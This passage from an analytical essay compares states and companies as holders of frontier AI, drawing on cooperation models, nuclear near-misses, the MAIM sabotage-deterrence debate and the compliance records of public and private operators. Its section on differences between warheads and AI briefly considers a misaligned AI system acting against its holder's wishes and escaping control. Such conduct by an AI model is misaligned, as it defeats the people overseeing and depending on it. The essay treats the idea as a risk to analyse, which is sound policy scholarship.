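If six companies can catch a cheat after one period but two states take four periods, the states need slightly more patience than the companies (0.84 against 0.83). Slow detection can therefore cancel the whole advantage of having fewer holders.

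It isn't clear whether companies or states would detect cheating sooner. Engineers move between companies and talk, and a company that has trained a better model usually wants to sell it. A state can hide its project on a guarded site, but it can also watch its rivals with spies and satellites. The answer depends largely on how AI agreements could be checked in practice.

The weight *δ* falls if the parties are less patient, and also if they think the game may soon end, for example because somebody is about to build superintelligence. Someone who discounts the future by 3% per period and sees a 14% chance that each period is the last has a *δ* of 0.97 × 0.86, or about 0.834. That is just above the 0.833 that the six companies need and just below the 0.841 that the two slow states need. As the perceived chance of an ending rises, both agreements fail.

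A government can punish companies that cheat, which the formula leaves out. If a company caught cheating must also pay a fine equal to one period's whole prize, six companies that detect cheating after one period need a *δ* of only 0.59 instead of 0.83. No court can impose such a fine on the United States or China. In practice companies also need the government's permission to cooperate, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

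The economist Mancur Olson gave a different reason to prefer small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a benefit goes to everyone, each member of a small group gets a larger share and is more likely to find the benefit worth providing alone. For example, suppose a holder that pauses its research loses 10 units but creates 30 units of benefit, shared equally among all holders. If there were two holders, each would get 15 units from a pause, so either would pause even if the other did nothing. If there were six, each would get only 5 and would wait for another to pause. Olson thought that large groups usually need compulsion, or rewards that go only to members who contribute.

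Olson also saw that companies sharing a market find it harder to cooperate than people sharing a public good. A company that stays out of an agreement to restrict output can take the customers that the others give up, so the agreement may need every company to join. A pacing agreement may likewise need every developer to join if a single one outside it can win the race. This is a good argument for having few holders, whether they are states or companies. But Olson's argument also depends on what each holder counts as a benefit. A government that cares about its citizens counts avoiding harm to all of them, while a company has financial reasons to count only avoiding harm to itself.

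Speed of detection is also central to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two companies developing a technology that grows more dangerous as it advances. Each can stop permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow. The argument also works for more than two companies, so a larger number doesn't by itself prevent them from stopping. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough between two companies, both may race until disaster strikes.

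Trust matters in this model too, meaning confidence that the rival isn't the kind that never stops. If trust is too low, even rational companies race to disaster. Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too. With enough trust, two rational companies very rarely race forever. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to the United States and China, but those countries would probably start with less trust than two American companies whose staff know each other.

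### Unequal rivals and a permanent lead

Most of these models give every rival the same position, but real holders are unequal, and the weaker ones may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player race in which unsafe moves brought more immediate money and faster progress, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. People took more of these risks when they fell behind. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In a real race everyone shares the danger, so the temptation could be stronger.

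*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, is more reassuring about laggards. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology before it has caught up. A leader can also get a laggard to hold back through a pact like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can enforce itself, because each side would lose something by breaking it. This sort of exchange may be easier for governments than for companies, because governments can offer trade, security guarantees and civilian technology, while a company that shares its discoveries gives away what it sells.

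The most serious omission from the repeated bargain is the possibility of a permanent lead. The bargain assumes that the others can eventually take the prize away from a cheat, but someone who secretly builds superintelligence might be able to prevent that and keep the prize for ever. In the formula, *k* then has no limit, *δ*ᵏ falls towards zero, and two rivals have as little reason to keep the bargain as ten do.

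Only fear of the catastrophe itself could then hold them back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this fear should be enough, because racing is not even in a country's own interest. According to the paper, racing raises the chance of several disasters and makes the opponent more likely to race, and the gains from winning may be smaller than people think. The paper therefore rejects the assumption, made by people who favour racing, that each side does best by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

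Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when fear of disaster is enough to make two profit-seeking companies pace themselves. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when either company's capabilities get ahead of it. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, mutual pacing is stable but always racing no longer is. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Pacing is easier if the companies care about losses to the rest of society as well as their own profits.

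## What nuclear restraint shows, and whether it carries over to AI

Nuclear weapons have been a long test of whether fear of catastrophe restrains rivals that nobody can punish. No government has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, although nine states now have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The weapons went unused even when Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and when India and Pakistan went to war after both had held nuclear tests in 1998.

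The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees 'concerning' rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). By January 2026 it had about 12,187, and the United States and Russia owned almost 86% of them. The total is still falling only because those two countries are dismantling warheads they had already retired, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The number in military stockpiles for potential use rose by roughly 130 in a year, to about 9,745. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports nine annual increases in a row.

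About 4,012 warheads are deployed on missiles or with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert. In a second count, for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the deployed number at 3,912. The two counts share authors but differ by 100 warheads, so outsiders clearly have to guess at part of the number. They will have to guess more from now on, because the last treaty that made the United States and Russia declare their deployed forces expired in February 2026.

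Governments that never used nuclear weapons still kept adding to the world's stock of them for about forty years. This makes the record harder to apply to AI, because people who fear loss of control think that building a powerful enough system could itself be catastrophic.

### Why nobody has used them

The usual explanation for nuclear restraint is deterrence. Attacking a government is pointless if it can still strike back, for example from submarines. Deterrence should prevent nuclear attacks on nuclear powers and their allies, but it doesn't explain why a nuclear power would spare a country that can't hit back. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also failed to deter some weaker enemies. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

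The political scientist Nina Tannenwald thinks a moral rule, as well as deterrence, has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she examined American decisions from Hiroshima to the Gulf War of 1991 and found that officials came to regard nuclear use as wrong in itself, partly because of worldwide protest. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained to colleagues that the taboo got in their way and would have to go, which suggests that people already felt bound by it.

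Vietnam fits her account, but the restraint there has other explanations too. American physicists who studied the option in 1966 found few targets worth a nuclear weapon, and feared that the Soviet Union or China might give the other side nuclear weapons to respond with. Americans' opposition to using nuclear weapons is also weaker than the word "taboo" suggests. In a study published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans about an imaginary war with Iran, and nearly 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and spare 20,000 American soldiers.

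Others think the world has mostly been lucky. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, came to believe this. Luck is compatible with the other two explanations, because deterrence and moral horror may stop a leader from choosing nuclear war but won't prevent false alarms, such as radar echoes from the moon that look like a missile attack.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What is hardest for it to explain | What it would need in AI |
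|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Restraint towards anyone who can retaliate | Restraint towards countries that can't | A threat that survives the rival's breakthrough |
| Taboo | Restraint even when use would be safe and useful | Public support for use in surveys | An act that people can recognise and condemn |
| Luck | Crises that small accidents settle, and eventually one that ends badly | Eight decades without a single use, if the annual risk was high | Nothing, because luck gives no reason to expect restraint |

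### Waltz and Sagan on the number of nuclear states

If deterrence explains the record, more nuclear states need not mean more danger. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued this in a 1981 essay subtitled *More May Be Better*. In his view, European leaders went to war in 1914 expecting to win quickly, but no leader can make that mistake about a nuclear war. He also argued that even a poor country can deter a superpower with a few warheads that would survive an attack. Waltz wanted the weapons to spread slowly, to give new owners and their neighbours time to adjust.

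Sagan answered that nuclear weapons are managed by organisations rather than states as a whole, and that organisations have routines, career interests and blind spots. Military officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do. They may also neglect to protect their own forces. American bombers stood exposed on a few bases until civilian analysts at RAND showed in the 1950s how easily a surprise attack could destroy them. Any organisation that handles thousands of dangerous objects for decades will also have accidents.

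Waltz and Sagan published their debate as a book in 1995 and later revised it to cover India and Pakistan. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, in Kashmir, and hundreds of soldiers died on each side. Waltz stressed that the fighting stayed limited. Sagan pointed out that Pakistan's generals had planned the operation, and that the prime minister later said they had not told him about it.

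Waltz's argument would support many holders of AI as easily as few, provided each could reliably punish an attacker. Sagan's argument gives reason to doubt that the United States would act as a single, careful decision-maker on AI. A national AI project would be an organisation with staff seeking promotion and keeping secrets, as every AI company is. Neither man compared states with companies, so their debate can't show which would be safer.

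### Three near-disasters

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a description of its signals, but the officers on board apparently never received it. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, and parts of the hull were hotter than 45°C.

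Witnesses disagree about what happened next. One officer remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, losing his temper while B-59 was under water and ordering his crew to prepare the torpedo. In another account, the danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American planes flew low and fired in front of it. Savitsky ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo, but a signalman with a searchlight got stuck in the hatch. The delay gave Vasili Arkhipov time to notice that the Americans were signalling and to call off the order. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade and could easily have been travelling on another submarine.

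The leaders' restraint also mattered. Soviet gunners shot down an American spy plane over Cuba the same day and killed its pilot, but President Kennedy put off retaliating. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Deterrence helps to explain why both men wanted a deal, but not what happened aboard B-59.

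The Soviet response to a false alarm on 26 September 1983 depended on one man's judgement. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow when the new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were terrible. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing, but he later said he had been only about half sure. Investigators blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

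Petrov had no power to launch anything. His superiors would still have had to believe the warning, and some specialists doubt that they would have fired on satellite data alone. So a wrong guess by Petrov would not have been enough to start a war, though nobody knows how close it would have come. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many of the systems that control nuclear forces. They assume that it mainly does support work such as maintenance and training, and doesn't advise on launches.

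On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of almost 4 megatons, around 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. As one of them fell, its parachute opened and its arming mechanism went through most of the steps that precede an explosion. One low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", prevented the last step. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, thought an electrical fault could easily have bypassed the switch.

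One can also argue that the switch did what it was designed to do, and American engineers later added stronger safeguards. But an explosion at Goldsboro would have been a catastrophe that neither deterrence nor the taboo could have prevented, because nobody was trying to use the bomb. Such an accident might not even have counted against the record of non-use in war.

### How much 81 quiet years can prove

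Suppose every year since 1945 has carried the same unknown chance of nuclear use, and that at the start every possible value of that chance seemed equally likely. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that, under these assumptions, after *n* years without an event the chance of it happening the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). For 81 years without nuclear use, that is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

A different calculation gives an upper bound. If the annual chance of use is *p*, the chance of 81 years without use is (1 − *p*)⁸¹, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3.6%. At any higher annual risk, there would have been less than a one-in-twenty chance of 81 years without use.

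The formula for the risk from several holders works for several years too, so the risk over fifty years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance per year | Chance over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 45% |
| 95% upper bound | 3.6% | 84% |
| Laplace's rule, counting 1945 as a year with use | 2.4% | 70% |
| A starting belief that gives more weight to very low and very high chances (Jeffreys's rule) | 0.6% | 26% |

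Even the first row departs slightly from Laplace's rule, under which each further year without nuclear use should lower the estimate. With that correction, the fifty-year figure is 50/132, or 38%. Laplace's starting assumption is also strange, because it implies a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year, before any evidence came in.

A more basic objection is that the risk has not been constant. October 1962 was surely more dangerous than October 1995. Governments have added safeguards since the 1960s, but there are now more nuclear states, and some are rivals with short missile flight times between them. An average over such different years may be a poor guide to the next fifty. The sums also count one small weapon fired at a ship and a war that destroys civilisation as the same event.

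Eighty-one years without nuclear war is weak evidence that states can manage catastrophic technology safely for generations. If the annual risk of nuclear war were 0.1%, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would be 92%. If the annual risk were 1.2%, the chance would still be 37%. The record is therefore only about two and a half times as likely at the lower risk.

The record is also weaker evidence about the number of holders than it first seems. The nine nuclear states have had the weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. Laplace's rule then gives a risk of about 0.2% per state per year, or 1.8% a year for nine states and 0.4% for two. But this assumes that every state adds the same risk. Only four states had nuclear weapons in 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis was between the two with the largest arsenals. If only the United States and the Soviet Union had kept the bomb, most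 of the same near-disasters would still have happened.

Survivors may also underestimate the risk because they can only look back on a history in which they survived. If any nuclear war killed everyone, then out of 1,000 copies of the world with a 3% annual risk of war, about 85 would still have historians after 81 years. With a 0.1% annual risk, about 922 would. All those historians would find no nuclear war in their past, however dangerous their world was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this distortion the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper.

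How much this distortion matters is disputed. In this example, about eleven out of twelve surviving worlds are the safe kind, so surviving is still some evidence of safety. Most uses of a nuclear weapon would also leave plenty of people to record them. The distortion is serious for disasters that kill nearly everyone, the kind some researchers fear from AI.

Near-disasters provide a partial check, since survivors can count them. A 2014 study for the London think tank Chatham House listed 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. If each case had an independent 5% chance of ending in nuclear use, there was a 49% chance that at least one would. If each had a 1% chance, the overall chance was 12%. Nobody knows the true probabilities. A near-disaster shows that something failed and something else worked, and governments have probably kept other cases secret.

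### Five differences between warheads and AI systems

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI has received its closest scrutiny in the debate over this proposal, where critics have asked which features of nuclear weapons made deterrence possible and whether AI has them.

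A nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim can see the missiles coming and usually knows who sent them, and the rest of the world can tell whether a nuclear weapon has been used. AI systems improve in small steps, none of which need look like an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, since a country could approach superintelligence gradually without ever giving its rival a good moment to respond. A taboo has the same difficulty. People could learn to abhor a particular act, such as letting AI systems redesign themselves with no human involved, but only if they could see it happen.

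Nuclear policy also has a blurrier line, between a civilian programme and a bomb. Wildeford and Delaney think that line is still clear and visible, which is mostly true, although American intelligence failed to foresee India's tests in 1998. So governments can police development as well as use, if somebody draws a line in the right place. A limit on the computing power used in a training run, as in MacAskill's plan, is an attempt to draw one for AI.

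Leaders also know what nuclear weapons do. They have seen photographs of Hiroshima, and Waltz's case for deterrence depends on them being able to picture the result. Scientists did get some effects wrong. An American test in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and researchers did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s. But everyone knew from August 1945 that one bomb could destroy a city.

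Nothing comparable exists for superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AI developers can't even predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also gain abilities after its training ends. Governments may disagree about whether superintelligence would bring world domination, extinction or just faster growth. This uncertainty could make a leader cautious, but it could also make a gamble look reasonable.

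Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, one of the scientists in charge of the Manhattan Project, reportedly would have stopped the work if the chance of the first bomb igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. His colleagues could calculate that chance from known physics. AI developers have no equivalent theory, so adopting Compton's threshold for superintelligence would at present mean not building it.

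A third difference is the material. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are slow and expensive to make. Analysts such as Kristensen and Korda can estimate a country's arsenal partly from how much of this material it has produced. Model weights are a file, which a thief can copy without the owner losing anything. When South Africa gave up nuclear weapons, it could take its bombs apart and let inspectors account for the uranium, but a country that promised to delete a model could keep a copy on a few disks.

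AI does need one scarce ingredient, though, which is advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to fissile material and want governments to track them similarly. The comparison works fairly well for training the largest models, because TSMC makes almost all the leading chips. It works less well once a model exists, since running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

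The two technologies also differ in origin. Governments built the bomb in secret for military use, and in 1946 Congress made nuclear materials a federal monopoly. Companies built frontier AI to sell it. Hundreds of millions of people now use it, and the same data centre can both serve customers and train new models. The nuclear record is therefore about a technology that states controlled from the start, whereas advocates of state control want governments to take control of AI after companies have already built and sold it.

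A government takeover could narrow this difference, though not the other four. It would bring AI under one command, but the chips would still be in commercial use around the world, and officials would have to run a fast-moving industry. State weapons programmes are often slow. The new American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget, according to Kristensen and Korda, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. Slowness might be welcome if every rival were equally slow. MIRI sees a danger in private development too, since a government may let its companies press ahead because it fears losing the race if it interferes.

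The last and most serious difference is that a misaligned AI system might act against its holder's wishes even while the holder is trying to keep the peace. Deterrence works on a person who is deciding whether to attack, and people lose control of warheads mainly through theft, accident and mistaken orders. The Goldsboro accident is a closer precedent for losing control of an AI system than the Cold War stand-off is, although the engineers at Goldsboro knew which switch the bomb's safety depended on.

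Fear of losing control could still restrain governments, because an escaped system would threaten the country that built it along with everyone else. But this fear is much easier to set aside than the fear of nuclear retaliation, which a government can expect less than an hour after launching missiles. A government that trains a dangerous model may see only good results for months, and its advisers may disagree about whether the danger is real.

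### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a form of deterrence can work despite these differences. A country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, and if it lost control of the system, those rivals would be in danger anyway. They would therefore sabotage a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

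The attacks would escalate in stages. A government could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. After that would come missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep this escalation from leading to war, the paper proposes that governments tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive.

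The plan's clearest limit is on what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A government can't follow both this plan and Aschenbrenner's. He wants an American project to be the first to reach something close to such a recursion, and he would move the work to hardened, guarded sites, which under MAIM would look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

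Many critics doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably reached only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips are spread over many sites, and a developer can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version. In war games a MIRI researcher had seen, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other's projects, yet both kept making progress. A few exercises prove little, but they suggest that sabotage may slow a race without ending it.

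Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a country that stops its project to avoid an attack loses much the same thing as one that carries on and gets attacked, so it may as well carry on. To change its mind, the attacker has to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which means escalating to attacks on other targets and risking retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than a nuclear war.

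Attackers would also need to know when to strike. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year. If an intelligence service would detect this 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years, only about a third of its alarms would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but any rare danger produces the same problem, as it did for the satellite system Petrov monitored. AI Frontiers describes how each government might attack early because it suspected that the other was about to do the same.

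A rival country is harder to monitor when it has many AI developers. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen frontier laboratories in the United States, some with several sites, while Chinese companies are harder for foreigners to infiltrate. Merging the American companies would give Beijing fewer places to watch, but this would make monitoring easier only if the merged project were no more secretive than the companies are now, and most people who want a merger want it partly for secrecy.

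Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics have taken the comparison with nuclear deterrence too literally. They argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, so states don't need forces that can survive a first strike, and a project can be disabled without anyone proving who did it. They expect that AI systems automating AI research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that the limits on AI projects needn't be exact. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit.

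Their best argument is that a race to superintelligence would be frightening with or without their plan, and that if governments are going to consider sabotage anyway, agreed limits and inspections should make them less likely to act on a mistake. This depends on governments being more willing to talk once they have threatened each other's data centres. MIRI also argues that the reasoning is circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack forbidden projects, but it can't tell which projects are forbidden until it has the inspections.

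Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. If MAIM means pre-emption, attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are better precedents for it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves cite American action against Iran. None of these target countries had nuclear weapons. Iraq responded to the 1981 raid by expanding a secret weapons programme.

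The precedents between great powers point the other way. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered a strike on China's test programme. The United States did neither, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964. Defenders of MAIM could answer that an early Chinese bomb didn't threaten to make the United States powerless, whereas superintelligence might. But American leaders could be fairly confident of that in 1964, and leaders in either country may be unable to judge the threat from a half-finished AI system with similar confidence.

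Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and put most of their effort into resilience, by dispersing data centres, protecting power grids and making sure that neither falls far behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the AI industry hard to disrupt, drawing on the Cold War measures that made a first strike unattractive. This approach is closer to what kept the nuclear peace, but it depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. If one country could pull ahead within months, its rivals would have little time to adapt, and well-protected data centres would make the leader harder to stop.

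MIRI would keep the threats but apply them much earlier, to making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. A chip factory or large data centre is far easier to detect than a research breakthrough, and attacking one would set a rival back further. Acting this early would also mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them. Governments would have to accept this while the danger was still a forecast, whereas with nuclear weapons they had already seen two cities destroyed in 1945.

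## The safety record of states and companies with other hazards

Only states have held nuclear weapons, so there is no record of how safely companies would have handled them. But both states and companies have run reactors, chemical plants and water supplies, and in a few industries researchers have compared state and private operators that do the same job under the same rules.

### Public and private operators under the same rules

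*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared how well public and private operators in the United States obeyed two environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, the study followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, about 89% of them public. The comparisons adjusted for differences such as past violations, local poverty and the state each facility was in.

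| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plant or hospital is a "high-priority violator" | 20% more likely |
| Water utility breaks health rules | 14% more violations |
| Water utility breaks testing and reporting rules | 29% more violations |
| Power plant or hospital pays a fine after a clean air violation | 20% less likely |

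These are relative differences, and some are small in absolute terms. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators, so a 20% higher likelihood is a difference of about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports to the federal government under the Clean Air Act, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant.

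Their explanation is political. A company can usually pass the cost of obeying a rule on to its customers, while a public agency has to ask politicians for the money. Fining a public agency also punishes the taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator could credibly threaten to shut down the US Navy. Agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which some people want to copy for AI, lost a series of rulings over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

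Government agencies' poorer compliance with environmental regulations is a warning about any plan for a government to both own and regulate frontier AI, but it doesn't show that private ownership is the answer. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that privatization was one possible solution, and that governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply. Missing a water test is also far less serious than causing a catastrophe.

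Research on American nuclear plants tests more directly whether profit makes companies careless. From the late 1990s, utilities with government-regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete in electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how safety changed at those reactors and at the ones the utilities kept over the same years. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that disrupted their output, fewer fires and less radiation exposure among workers, although they also produced more electricity.

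Hausman thinks the new owners improved maintenance because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. She adds that this incentive works only if a regulator can close an unsafe plant, and that an owner expecting to close a plant soon might skip repairs. An AI company that expects to lose the race may similarly have few future profits to protect.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of malfunctions after correcting what they saw as errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller benefit, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) published a reply. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales don't seem to have made the reactors less safe. But most of the sellers were also private companies, so the studies test the effect of commercial pressure, not state ownership. They also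 count minor failures, because there have been too few major ones to compare.

### What states have hidden

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that in 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up an organisation, later called Biopreparat, that hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. At its height it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, and civilian research was never much more than 15% of the work at any site. The Ministry of Defence probably employed another 15,000 people at its own facilities. Before 1985 the country had missiles ready to carry plague.

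Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes in its Biopreparat network, defected in 1989. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat's sites in January 1991. The Soviet government had hidden the scale of a banned programme for about fifteen years, even though tens of thousands of people worked on it.

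The Soviet Union was less successful at hiding the escape of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk on 2 April 1979. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 66 deaths. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He thought hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city centre, though nobody can check that figure. Staff had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

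Officials blamed contaminated meat. Police shot stray dogs, and inspectors burned uninspected meat at roadblocks. The military didn't tell local doctors what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that the doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. The first press reports appeared later in 1979. American intelligence analysts then went back to their satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Soviet doctors were still defending the meat story in 1988, and some of the American scientists who heard them found it plausible.

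The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992, thirteen years after the outbreak, that military work had caused it. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson and colleagues interviewed families, read gravestones and plotted where each patient had probably been during the day. Most had been in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the laboratory, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes next to the laboratory. The classes began on 2 April, and of the possible dates for the release, that was the only one when the wind blew along the strip.

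The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 was much harder to hide. Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet government confirmed the accident that night, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. The government kept the cause secret for longer. On 3 July, the head of the official investigation blamed the staff but also told the Soviet leadership that the reactor's design was dangerous, according to a record of the meeting published in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). Plants with this type of reactor had made 381 emergency shutdowns in five years. One flaw was that the emergency control rods, which should stop the nuclear reaction, could at first speed it up at the bottom of the core.

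Less than two months later, Soviet scientists told an international meeting in Vienna that the accident happened because the operators had broken an unlikely combination of rules. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found this plausible. The advisers revised their account in the IAEA report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after two Soviet committees and other researchers had produced new evidence about the reactor's design.

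Estimates of the deaths from the Chernobyl accident differ widely. The IAEA reports that high doses of radiation killed 28 plant staff and emergency workers. A World Health Organization study projected up to 9,000 additional cancer deaths, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*, while Greenpeace blamed the accident for 200,000 deaths between 1990 and 2004.

Democracies have kept similar secrets. The US government made plutonium for its weapons at Hanford, in Washington state, and the site released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s and 1950s. One release, in December 1949, was deliberate, apparently to test ways to detect Soviet plutonium production. Local people learned of it only in 1986, when the Department of Energy, under pressure from journalists and campaigners, published about 19,000 pages of records. Nobody knows how many people the iodine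 harmed. A large study of people who grew up nearby found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. The government is still cleaning up its weapons sites, at a cost likely to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

FBI agents investigating pollution raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, in 1989. Its operator, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Rockwell was a private contractor working for the government, as was General Electric, which ran Hanford in 1949. Aschenbrenner expects roughly this arrangement for AI. American power companies that ran reactors in the same decades had to answer to an outside regulator, whereas the Department of Energy and its predecessors largely supervised their own weapons plants and could classify what went wrong.

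### What companies have hidden

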